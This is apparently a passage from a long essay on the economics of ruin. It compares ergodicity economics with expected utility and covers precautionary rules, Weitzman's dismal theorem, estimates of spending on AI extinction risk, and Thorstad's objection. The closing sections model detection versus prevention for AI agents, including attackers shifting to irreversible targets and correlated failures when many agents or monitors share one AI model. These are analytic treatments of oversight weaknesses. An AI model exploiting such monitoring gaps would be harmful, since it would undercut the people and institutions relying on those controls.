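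Time-average growth has the opposite defect. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any chance of total loss in each round, however small, gives an expected growth rate of minus infinity. Yearly risks of 1 in 10 and 1 in a billion therefore get the same score. The same problem arises when an analyst assigns infinite damage to ruin.

### What economists reply

Peters's coin is a good argument against maximising average money, but not against maximising averages in general. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, people should maximise the average *utility* of the outcomes, which need not be proportional to money, and many people should therefore refuse the coin. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, staking everything changes it by an average of (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2, or about −0.05, so the person declines. The best stake is again 25 per cent.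 *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, an early paper by Peters, describes its central equation as mathematically equivalent to the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century.

Doctor and colleagues add that expected utility theory does not assume ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, and the choice can be a single decision by one person. Nobody has to receive the average or imagine sharing money with copies of themselves in parallel worlds. Doctor and colleagues also point out that Peters's own theory does require an ergodic quantity.

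The two approaches part company over people whose utility is not logarithmic. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares them on a standard problem, how much of one's wealth to hold in shares. Let μ be the expected return on shares, r the safe rate of interest and σ the volatility of shares. Then

growth-maximising share = (μ − r)/σ²

expected-utility share = (μ − r)/(γσ²)

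where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The answers match only when γ is 1, the logarithmic case. If shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe rate and have a volatility of 20 per cent, maximising growth means that everyone should put 125 per cent of their wealth into shares, borrowing the extra quarter. An investor with a γ of 3 would choose 42 per cent. *A resource theory of gambling* (2025) describes the same long-standing complaint about growth-maximising bets, that they ignore differences in how much risk people can tolerate.

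The economist Paul Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, first published in 1971, argued against the idea that a long enough series of gambles makes these differences irrelevant. His example, which the teaching website Fight Finance presents beside Peters's coin, returns $2.70 or $0.30 for each dollar staked, with equal probability. The average result is $1.50, but the long-run growth factor is √(2.7 × 0.3) = 0.9 per round. For someone whose utility is the square root of wealth, one round multiplies expected utility by (√2.7 + √0.3)/2, or about 1.095, and n rounds multiply it by 1.095ⁿ. Such a person should accept every round, even knowing that the money will almost certainly dwindle to nothing, because the small chance of a vast fortune is worth it to them. Peters objects in the same early paper that the freedom to choose a utility function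 lets people justify recklessness. That is a fair criticism of some utility functions, but it relies on a judgement about which risks are reasonable, and his method was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) defends growth-maximising bets, known as Kelly bets, but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct, including that a growth-maximiser can lose heavily however long the game lasts. Ziemba illustrates this with 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 per cent on the amount staked. The median Kelly bettor turned $1,000 into about $17,000, but the unluckiest finished with $18. Betting half as much cut the median to about $8,000, but raised the worst result to $145 and the number who finished ahead from 870 to 954. Ziemba thinks giving up some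 growth for more security is reasonable, but the mathematics of growth doesn't determine how much to give up. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* adds that with risky gambles, a growth-maximiser can take a very long time to come out ahead.

Doctor and colleagues offer a more extreme case. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds:

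- *Process A* divides wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving a tiny fraction of a cent.
- *Process B* multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with a probability of 99.99 per cent. Otherwise it multiplies wealth by 10 to the power −200,000, which leaves nothing.

B gives a chance of more than 99.9 per cent of ending with $10 million, and almost anyone would choose it. But a growth-maximiser would choose A, because its average growth, measured in powers of ten, is −3 a round, while B's is 0.9999 − 20, or about −19. Peters and Gell-Mann could reply that they designed their criterion for long sequences and say it offers little insight into one-shot gambles. Over 100,000 rounds, B would almost certainly end in disaster. But with that reply they would concede that the right choice depends on how many rounds the player expects to face, which a long-run growth rate leaves out.

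Toda's weakest objection is that ergodicity economics is pseudoscience because it makes too few testable predictions. He derives one such prediction himself in the shares example, and experimenters have tested others. He makes a stronger objection when he asks what the theory recommends to someone who earns, saves and spends over a lifetime. Economists routinely solve such problems, whereas Peters and Gell-Mann treat only wealth that changes by pure addition or pure multiplication.

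### How much to give up to avoid ruin

Suppose a person faces a 1 per cent chance of a large loss and can pay to remove that risk. The table shows the largest share of wealth worth paying under four utility functions, where x is wealth.

| Utility | To avoid losing half | To avoid losing 99.9% | To avoid losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| x (average money) | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| √x | 0.6% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
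| ln x (time-average growth) | 0.7% | 6.7% | Anything short of everything |
| −1/x² | 1.5% | 99% | Anything short of everything |

The third row uses Peters and Gell-Mann's rule for wealth that compounds. The results are sensible for a loss of half, but in the last column the person would pay almost everything to avoid even a one-in-a-billion chance of total loss. Counting ruin as a 99.9 per cent loss reduces the payment to 6.7 per cent, but choosing the 99.9 per cent figure amounts to setting a price of ruin.

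Part of Peters's argument holds despite these objections. When losses compound and nobody shares them, the average result across many players poorly predicts how any one of them will do, and when a loss ends the game, a player can't make up for it by playing on. The stronger claims fail. Expected values are still meaningful for someone who faces a decision only once, and knowing that a process is non-ergodic does not tell us how much to sacrifice to avoid ruin.

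### Do people follow time averages?

Several experiments have tested whether people adjust their caution depending on whether repeated gambles add to their money or multiply it. Meder and colleagues gave 18 volunteers 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) on each of two days. On one day, abstract images added or subtracted fixed sums, and on the other they multiplied the volunteer's money by factors ranging from roughly one half to roughly two. Once the volunteers had learned what the images did, they made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles. The researchers then picked ten of the chosen gambles at random, played them out and paid the result.

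The researchers summarised each person's choices with a risk-aversion number, which is 0 for someone who maximises average money and 1 for someone with logarithmic utility. Maximising growth requires 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day, and the most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15. The raw choices fit the prediction less well. On the 25 choices a day where maximising average money and maximising logarithmic utility favoured different options, volunteers chose the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. They also chose it 49 per cent of the time on the additive day, when maximising growth required avoiding it.

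Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of this experiment. The volunteers received only the final payout, so expected utility should apply to that sum, not to each choice in isolation. Multiplication is also harder to judge than addition, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. A second experiment, *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, found that people were more cautious under multiplication only when they had to decide quickly.

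In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), including Peters, ran a larger version with a plan registered in advance. They analysed data from 58 people, who each made 160 choices per session. This time participants could see their wealth on the screen, every choice changed it immediately, and the payout was proportional to the final total. The group estimates were 0.10 for addition and 1.06 for multiplication, and all 58 people were more cautious under multiplication. People who were more cautious in one session still tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

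This is strong evidence that people respond to how gambles repeat, but weaker evidence against expected utility, because Skjold and colleagues compared growth maximisation with a version of the theory that applies one fixed utility function to each choice separately. Someone with logarithmic utility for the *final* payout could show a similar pattern, because later rounds of a long additive game may add far more than the player has now, so a single gamble matters little and there is less reason for caution. The participants also couldn't lose their own money, and the researchers stepped in when in-game wealth became too high or too low. An experiment on how people bet also can't show how a government ought to weigh the risk of extinction.

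### Many firms and one civilisation

An average over many victims means much to any one of them only if they share their losses. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), the earlier version of Peters's paper, states that the members of an ensemble must exchange resources to obtain its average, which is often impossible. The coin game shows how much sharing can achieve if players toss separate coins, then pool their money and divide it equally after every round.

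| Players in the pool | Long-run growth per round for each player |
|---|---|
| 1 | −5.1% |
| 2 | −0.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% |
| 10 | +4.0% |
| 100 | +4.9% |

If three players pool their money and split it equally after each round, the losing game becomes a winning one, though the odds of each coin flip are unchanged. With a hundred players, each gets almost the whole ensemble average of 5 per cent. Firms that face independent cyberattacks and buy insurance share their risks in a similar way, so expected damage is a good measure for them.

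Samuelson asked in *Risk and Uncertainty* whether an insurance company reduces its risk by doubling the number of ships it insures. If the ships are independent, the spread of the company's total losses grows by a factor of about 1.4, and only the spread per ship falls. Shared weaknesses, such as the shops' common till system, limit the benefit of pooling. In the extreme case, where every player in the table bets on the same toss, wealth shrinks by 5.1 per cent a round however large the pool is.

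Humanity cannot pool its losses with other civilisations, but regions can help one another. If a disaster destroyed one continent's power grid, other continents could send equipment and food. For such disasters, the world is partly an ensemble. For extinction or a permanent loss of control everywhere, the world follows a single path, and a favourable average over hypothetical copies of Earth would not help people on this one.

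An average can reflect the permanence of ruin if it includes the income that ruin would destroy. Suppose that attacks destroy 2 per cent of the world's income each year and that the yearly chance of ruin is 0.01 per cent. A new defensive tool halves the damage but doubles the chance of ruin. Expected damage, which leaves out ruin, favours the tool in every year. An ensemble average of income covers many imagined copies of the world and counts ruined ones as zero. The tool raises this average for about a century and then lowers it, because fewer copies survive. Summed over all future years, the average counts heavily against the tool, because expected income equals 9,800 years of undamaged income without it and 4,950 with it.

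## Should avoiding ruin outrank reducing average damage?

Defences against everyday losses and defences against ruin often compete for the same money. Economists and risk analysts have proposed several rules for choosing between them.

### Four rules for one choice

Suppose the world loses $100 billion a year to recoverable attacks and has a 20 in a million chance of ruin each year. It can afford one of three defences (all the figures are invented):

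| Defence | Expected damage per year | Chance of ruin per year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic repair of software flaws | $60 billion | 20 in a million |
| Backup systems that work without networks | $100 billion | 10 in a million |
| Switching off most networks for good | $5 trillion | 9 in a million |

Four rules give the following advice:

- *Minimise expected damage.* The world should choose automatic repair, because this rule ignores ruin.
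- *Add ruin at a finite price.* The total to minimise is expected damage plus the chance of ruin times the price of ruin. Backups cost $40 billion a year more in damage than automatic repair and remove a 10 in a million chance of ruin, so they are better if the price of ruin is above $40 billion/0.00001, or $4 quadrillion. The shutdown is best only at a price above $4.9 quintillion.
- *Minimise the chance of ruin first.* The world should choose the shutdown.
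- *Minimise damage subject to a cap on the chance of ruin.* A cap of 25 in a million favours automatic repair, and a cap of 15 in a million favours backups. No defence meets a cap of 5 in a million.

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety first" rule in 1952 for investors who want above all to avoid a disastrous result. Investors rarely know the exact chance of disaster, so Roy used an upper limit on it. If an investment has an average return of m and a standard deviation of σ, the chance that it returns a disastrous amount d or less is at most

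σ²/(m − d)²

Roy's investor picks the investment with the lowest limit. A higher average return reduces the limit, so Roy's rule still depends on averages. A *lexical* rule is stricter. It ranks options by their chance of ruin and uses average damage only to break exact ties, which almost never occur. It would recommend the shutdown, at $5 trillion a year, even if the shutdown reduced the chance of ruin by only one in a trillion.

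A cap on the probability of ruin avoids this extreme and lets a regulator act before anyone agrees on what the future is worth. But once an option meets the cap, reducing its risk further counts for nothing. Setting a cap also puts an implicit dollar value on ruin. Tightening it from 15 to 9.5 in a million would force the world to accept an extra $4.9 trillion of damage a year to remove a one in a million chance of ruin. A government that did this knowingly would be treating ruin as a loss of at least $4.9 quintillion.

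### If ruin has infinite cost

Taleb and colleagues argue that no finite benefit can justify a risk of ruin. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the whole time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinity.

But all three defences in the example leave some chance of ruin, so all three have infinite expected damage. The argument can't even show that a 10 in a million chance of ruin is better than a 20 in a million chance. Comparing the probabilities directly would solve that problem, but this is the lexical rule again, which accepts any increase in average damage for a tiny reduction in the chance of ruin.

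Counting every permanent loss as infinite is also doubtful. The loss of a single painting would then be infinite, and permanent benefits such as the eradication of a disease should have infinite value. Ruin does infinite harm only if the world would otherwise have lasted forever. If other causes have a 0.01 per cent chance of ending the world each year, its expected future is about 10,000 years, so the loss is finite.

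Taleb and colleagues limit their precautionary principle to systemic and irreversible harm, which can spread through a connected world and end in total ruin. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. They would therefore put severe limits on genetically modified crops, which they consider a global risk, but they regard the harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited. When an action could cause ruin, they say people should avoid it or change it until it no longer could.

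This reply answers the complaint that the principle would forbid all ordinary risks. It also gives clear advice when a safe alternative exists, such as when a farmer can plant conventional seed. But the example has no safe alternative, because doing nothing leaves the chance of ruin at 20 in a million. Limiting the principle to systemic harm identifies which decisions need special care, but it doesn't rank the options in each decision.

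Taleb and colleagues have a better argument, which people can accept even if they think the harm from ruin is very large but finite. Conclusive evidence of ruin would come too late to be useful, so people who want to take a systemic risk should have to show that it is safe.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derived an infinite expected loss in a different way, a result that became known as the dismal theorem. The infinity comes from uncertainty about how likely extreme disasters are, not from assuming that any particular disaster causes infinite loss.

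His model uses a standard assumption about how much people value consumption, C. An extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of its present level, an extra unit becomes 100 times as valuable. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption, with present consumption set to 1. The amount that people would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

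β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β measures their patience. If Y follows a normal distribution with a known spread, this amount is finite. In practice, people have to estimate the spread from limited data. Once Weitzman allows for every spread that the data can't rule out, extreme falls in consumption become rare only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially.

Suppose the probability density of a fall of size y in the logarithm of consumption shrinks like 1/y¹⁰. Between a fall of 10 and a fall of 20, the density drops by a factor of about 1,000, but with η = 2, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises by a factor of almost 500 million. Larger falls therefore add more to the average value of an extra unit, which is infinite. More data makes the density shrink faster, but no finite amount of data makes the average finite.

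Weitzman keeps the amount people should pay for safety finite by imposing a limit similar to the "value of a statistical life" (the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death), but applied to the end of civilisation. This limit in effect puts a price on ruin, and the results of a cost-benefit analysis depend heavily on it.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that heavy tails alone don't produce an infinite loss. In a simplified version of the model, he assumes that the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, and that utility is proportional to −c^(1−η). Expected utility is then finite if

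k + 2 − η > 0

With η = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the left side is 1, so the expected loss is finite. With η = 3.5 and k = 1, it is −0.5, so the expected loss is infinite. The expected loss is therefore infinite only if the tail is heavy enough for the chosen risk aversion and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Nordhaus finds it unrealistic for a utility function to treat near-zero consumption as infinitely bad. Such a function implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad. He also points out that an infinite expected loss need not affect policy, because if no policy can prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they are equally likely under every option.

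Evidence on whether real tails are heavy enough for the dismal theorem to hold is mixed. Nordhaus found that the tails of past collapses in consumption were not, though a record of economies that survived is weak evidence about ruin. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined estimates of the damage from carbon emissions and found support for the theorem in one of three common climate-economy models, at low discount rates.

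Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less than the name "dismal theorem" suggests, since both would limit how bad the worst outcome can be. Nordhaus gives good reasons to reject an infinite loss, but Weitzman is right that the choice of limit can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

### Pricing ruin with present lives

To set a price of ruin, one has to value what ruin would destroy. In a lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh includes survival in a standard formula for social welfare:

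W = E[∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) × u(c_t) × S_t dt]

Here u(c_t) is the welfare people get from consumption at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession reduces c_t for a while, but extinction sets every later term to zero. The price of ruin is the value of those lost terms in today's money.

In Leigh's model, the chance of extinction rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the stock of defensive capacity. The model resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for the attacker's success, but the outcome is ruin, and A and D describe what a whole society can do rather than the budgets of two opponents. Screening orders for synthetic DNA slows the growth of A, and better disease surveillance raises D. Leigh expects markets to produce too much A and too little D, because firms profit from new capabilities while the benefits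 of safety go largely to rivals and future generations. He gives no numbers for the function, so readers can't use it to tell which of two defences is better.

The main estimates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) give no weight to future generations. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person.

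Because spending may not remove all of the risk, Jones has people choose the amount x that maximises

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

where y is income, δ(x) is the risk of extinction that remains after spending x, and βV is the discounted value of the rest of their lives. They should keep spending until the benefit of a little more safety equals the benefit of a little more consumption. In his baseline case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. No amount of spending can remove more than half of this risk, and spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67 per cent.

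| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as one extra generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. (Leigh's baseline figure of above 8 per cent is actually this average.) Spending at least 1 per cent was best in 65 per cent of the simulations, and spending nothing in 33 per cent. In the baseline case, spending nothing would be best if the initial risk were 0.1 per cent. The case for large spending therefore depends on the size of the risk and on how well money can reduce it, and Jones assumes plausible ranges for both.

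Jones's method can also help choose between the three defences. The break-even price of $4 quadrillion works out to $500,000 for each of 8 billion people. Jones values an American's remaining life at about 180 times annual consumption. At that ratio, a life is worth $500,000 to someone who consumes about $2,800 a year. Average consumption worldwide is higher, so backups are better than automatic repair even if only present people matter. Justifying the shutdown would require a value of about $600 million per person.

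### How much risk is growth worth?

A price of ruin also affects how much danger people should accept in return for a benefit. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that would raise economic growth from 1.75 per cent to 30 per cent a year but might cause immediate extinction. Let W₀ be total welfare without the AI and W₁ total welfare if it proves safe. The highest acceptable probability of extinction, p, satisfies

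(1 − p) × W₁ = W₀, so p = 1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends mainly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the results are:

| θ | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The paper's table and final discussion give 0.28 per cent for the middle case, but one passage gives 0.0028 per cent.) When θ is 1, welfare can rise without limit, so fast growth is worth a large risk. When θ is 1.5, welfare from consumption has an upper limit, and people in the model are already so close to it that even 30 per cent growth adds very little.

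Growiec and Prettner consider a θ above 1 more realistic, but the very low figures for acceptable risk also depend on how good life already is. The published results imply that people in the model now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. If they consumed only 100 times that amount, the same formula with θ = 1.5 would give an acceptable risk of about 6 per cent.

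Even with θ = 1, the model's planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that economists usually estimate θ from individual behaviour, which may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat the risk of its own extinction.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* argues that counting future generations fully doesn't necessarily make the harm from ruin almost unlimited if the risk is high and stays high, even though humanity could survive for millions of years.

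Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value of v, and each century brings a chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk but has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − (1 − f)r, an increase of fr. Surviving it secures this century's value, v, as well as an expected future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The value of the policy is therefore

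fr × v/r = fv

Halving a 20 per cent risk of extinction lowers the risk by ten times as much as halving a 2 per cent risk, but the future it protects is only a tenth as long. The level of risk therefore cancels out, and either policy is worth half a century. But if two policies each remove one percentage point of risk, the one in the safer world is worth more.

Thorstad tests several ways to escape this result. A policy that cuts a 20 per cent risk per century by a tenth in every century is still worth only five ninths of a century. If each century is more valuable than the last, the benefits grow, but mostly when the risk is low. When value rises in proportion to the square of the number of centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5 present centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and about 50,000 at 0.2 per cent.

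A short period of danger makes more difference. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for a while and then falls to 0.1 per cent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. (The text of the paper gives 160 for the two-century case, but its formula and table give 16.)

Thorstad's argument is a good reply to people who both expect lasting danger and claim that safety has astronomical value. But fv can still be large. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth ten years of everything humanity values. The argument also doesn't change Jones's estimates for present people, and Thorstad accepts that some safety measures may be justified by their benefits to people alive today alone.

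His model also implies that how much is lost through ruin from one danger depends on how likely the others are. A defence against engineered diseases is worth more in a world that has already made nuclear war unlikely, because that world has a longer expected future to protect. Analysts can miss this if they estimate each danger separately.

### Discounting and people not yet born

A discount rate reduces the value of the future in much the same way as a lasting risk of extinction. If every year of survival has the same value before discounting, the future is worth 1/(ρ + h) years of present welfare, where ρ is the yearly discount rate and h is the yearly risk of extinction.

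| Hazard | No discounting | Discounting at 1% a year | Discounting at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Infinite | 100 years | 33 years |
| 0.01% a year | 10,000 years | 99 years | 33 years |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 years | 91 years | 32 years |
| 20% a century | 448 years | 82 years | 31 years |

Thorstad's argument matters mainly to people who discount the future very little, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent, the discounted loss from ruin is almost the same whether later centuries are safe or dangerous.

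Economists often discount money at 3 to 5 per cent a year, partly because they expect future people to be richer. Leigh objects to applying such rates to human lives because, at 5 per cent, one life today would count for more than 8 billion lives in 500 years. This is a strong objection to discounting survival at a high rate, although people can still discount the future for the chance that nobody will be alive then.

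Some philosophers deny that extinction is bad for people who would never exist. On a strict *person-affecting* view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so extinction is terrible because of what it does to the people alive at the time. On the *total* view, it is also bad because it prevents all the good lives that would have followed.

Whether ruin deserves special treatment depends partly on whether future lives count. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only the deaths of existing people count, the second war is about 1 per cent worse. Extinction is then the far end of the tail, and an analyst could measure it like any other disaster, by the number of deaths. On the total view, which also counts the people who would have been born later, the difference between the two wars may be greater than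 the difference between the first war and peace.

Governments may not need to settle this question to justify spending more on preventing catastrophes. *Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more. It adds that the argument from future generations goes too far for a democratic government, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

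### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Treating extinction as a finite loss can still produce strange advice if the loss is large enough. Leigh cites an estimate on which future people could outnumber all past and present people by a billion billion to one. About 100 billion people have lived so far, which implies about 10²⁹ future people. If each of them counts fully, reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁹ would save 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. By this arithmetic, a government should let everyone now alive die in exchange for such a reduction, if enough people could somehow replace them. Philosophers call this willingness to sacrifice almost anything for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit *fanaticism*.

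One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But small risks add up, so a government that applied the threshold to each experiment separately could still approve a large total risk. Applying it to the combined risk would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which experiments to combine. Another response is to cap the amount of harm that ruin counts as. This avoids the problem of splitting risks, but once the cap is reached, additional future lives get no weight.

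The objection is much weaker if the risk is substantial. In a survey cited by Jones, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. If those estimates are even roughly right, large reductions in risk may be possible, and the value ordinarily placed on the lives of people alive today is enough to justify spending money on them. If the true figure is one in a billion, the case for sacrificing much to reduce it depends almost entirely on the value of future people.

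## Can defence lower average damage and leave the chance of ruin unchanged?

In the earlier choice between three defences, automatic repair of software flaws cut expected damage by $40 billion a year and left the chance of ruin unchanged. Real defences can have the same effect, because many work by limiting or repairing damage that has already begun. Some can make ruin more likely, by changing what attackers aim at or how much people have to lose.

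### Repair works only on what people can repair

Two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing for themselves and not for their employers, have worked out this argument in detail. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study AI agents, systems that take actions such as moving money or changing records. They write the severity of a harmful action as

severity = magnitude × (1 − ψ)

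where ψ is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of repairing the damage once someone has detected it.

Suppose a false entry in a bank's records would cost $1 million, monitoring catches 90 per cent of such entries in time, and backups can restore the records in 80 per cent of those cases. Then ψ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the average loss is $280,000. Perfect detection would reduce the average loss to $200,000. If the agent instead makes a $1 million payment that nobody can recall, the chance of repair is zero, and the bank loses the full amount however quickly it notices. Nagaraj and Lee use "prevention" to mean that the agent cannot take the action at all, for example because it has no authority to make irrevocable payments.

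Their first chapter shows how this sets a minimum for expected shortfall, here the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of customer sessions. In their example, a session has up to a 0.59 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. Such transfers make up 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions, so expected shortfall is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $30,000. Many of the simulated transfers were larger, which raised expected shortfall to about $148,000. The bank in the example wants it to be no more than $2,500, which no amount of detection or rollback can achieve.

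This conclusion assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible act before it takes effect. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the floor falls in proportion to the share of these acts that review can stop. To meet the $2,500 limit in the simulated example, review would have to stop about 98 per cent of them, which is a demanding engineering problem but not an impossible one. They stress that their parameters are illustrative and not estimated from real systems.

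### When attackers change targets

Detection can affect ruin indirectly if attackers respond to it. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year. Ninety-nine are against recoverable targets, and each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and causing $1 billion in damage. The other is against an irreversible target and has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing ruin. Better detection then cuts the success rate against recoverable targets from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but doesn't change the chance that the other attempt causes ruin.

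| Situation | Expected damage per year | Chance of ruin per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before better detection | $9.9 billion | 0.1% |
| Better detection, same targets | $0.99 billion | 0.1% |
| Better detection, 19 attempts move to irreversible targets | $0.8 billion | 2.0% |
| Better detection, attackers give up 19 attempts | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |

If attackers keep the same targets, detection is a clear improvement. It cuts expected damage by nine tenths and leaves the chance of ruin unchanged. If 19 attempts move, so that the split becomes 80 and 20, the chance of ruin is

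1 − 0.999²⁰ = 1.98 per cent

Expected damage has fallen by $9.1 billion, but the change is for the worse for anyone who prices ruin above about $480 billion, which is only $60 for each person alive. The last two rows have the same expected damage, so a government that looked only at annual losses could not tell whether the attackers who no longer cause those losses had given up or switched to something worse.

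Attackers who want a profit have no reason to make this move. Only people who want ruin or don't care whether they cause it would make it, and there may be very few of them. But if just one attempt moves, the chance of ruin doubles to 0.2 per cent, while expected damage falls by another $10 million.

Nagaraj and Lee model the same response in their fifth chapter. Their attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between attacks that detection can stop and attacks that it can't, which they treat as the source of irreversible harm. Each kind's harm grows with the square root of the effort put into it. Without detection, the attacker puts 14 per cent of the effort into the second kind. As detection improves, this share rises to almost 100 per cent, so ordinary harm falls from 0.93 units to almost nothing while irreversible harm rises from 0.15 to 0.40. Total harm falls by more than 60 per cent.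 If the defender puts the same capability into prevention instead, irreversible harm falls to zero.

The figure of 2.7 comes straight from the chosen parameters. The share of effort rises about sevenfold, and the square root of seven is roughly 2.7. Other parameters would give another figure, and the direction of the result depends on two further assumptions:

- *Fixed effort.* The attacker never gives up or takes up some other activity. If detection made attacking less worthwhile overall, irreversible harm might not rise.
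- *Undetected means irreversible.* Attacks that detection misses are often easy to put right. A thief who turns from well-monitored bank accounts to poorly monitored ones causes losses that the bank can refund.

Effort can also move in the other direction. In the same equations, removing the irreversible option shifts all the effort to ordinary attacks and raises ordinary harm by about 8 per cent if there is no detection. Prevention alone can therefore lower the chance of ruin while increasing average damage.

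Nagaraj and Lee conclude from a related model that a defender facing a capable enough attacker should spend nothing on detection. In their example, this happens once the attacker's capability passes 2.46 on an arbitrary scale. Below that threshold, the best policy is a mixture of detection and prevention. Even if attackers never changed targets, there would still be a threshold, at 3.69. The advice to abandon detection therefore comes largely from their assumptions that detection does nothing against irreversible harm and that prevention makes an attack both harder and less worth attempting.

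A better argument for prevention concerns cost over time. Detection has to improve whenever attackers do, whereas a dangerous permission that nobody holds stays harmless however skilled attackers become. In their sixth chapter, the total cost of keeping up with attackers is proportional to

1/(r − g)

where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of the attackers' capability. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, their example gives a cost of 5 units if attackers do not improve, 10 if they improve by 5 per cent a year and 50 at 9 per cent. At 10 per cent or more, no finite budget is enough. Removing the dangerous permission costs 2 units, once. These sums buy different things, since detection limits ordinary harm and removal eliminates one kind of irreversible harm. The advantage also shrinks if more capable attackers keep finding new ways to cause irreversible harm, because defenders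 must then keep paying for prevention as well.

### One model behind many systems

Even without an attacker, the chance of ruin can also rise while average damage falls, if systems that used to fail separately begin to fail together. Suppose a city has three separate control systems for its power supply and needs only one of them. Each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, so the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. The city then moves all three to a better AI model, which halves each system's chance of failure to 0.5 per cent. But a fifth of the remaining risk comes from a flaw that would disable all three at once. The expected number of failures falls from 0.03 to 0.015 a year, while the chance of losing all three rises to about 1 in 1,000.

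Nagaraj and Lee show in their second chapter that adding more agents does not solve this problem. Let μ be the average harm from an agent's own faults, M the harm to each agent from a fault in the shared model, and q the chance of such a fault. As the number of agents grows, expected shortfall per agent for the worst share p of cases approaches

M × q/p + μ

provided that q is no larger than p. With M = 1, μ = 0.15, q = 3 per cent and p = 5 per cent, the limit is 0.75, more than four times the expected harm of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. If the agents had no fault in common, expected shortfall would approach 0.15. The same difficulty affects AI monitors, since many copies of one monitor tend to make the same mistakes.

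A shared system may also be a more attractive target, because the harm from attacking it grows with the number of agents that depend on it, while the harm from attacking a single agent does not. In one example, an attacker who wants disruption prefers the shared system once five agents use it. A profit-seeker, who has more to fear from being caught, prefers it only once 36 agents use it.

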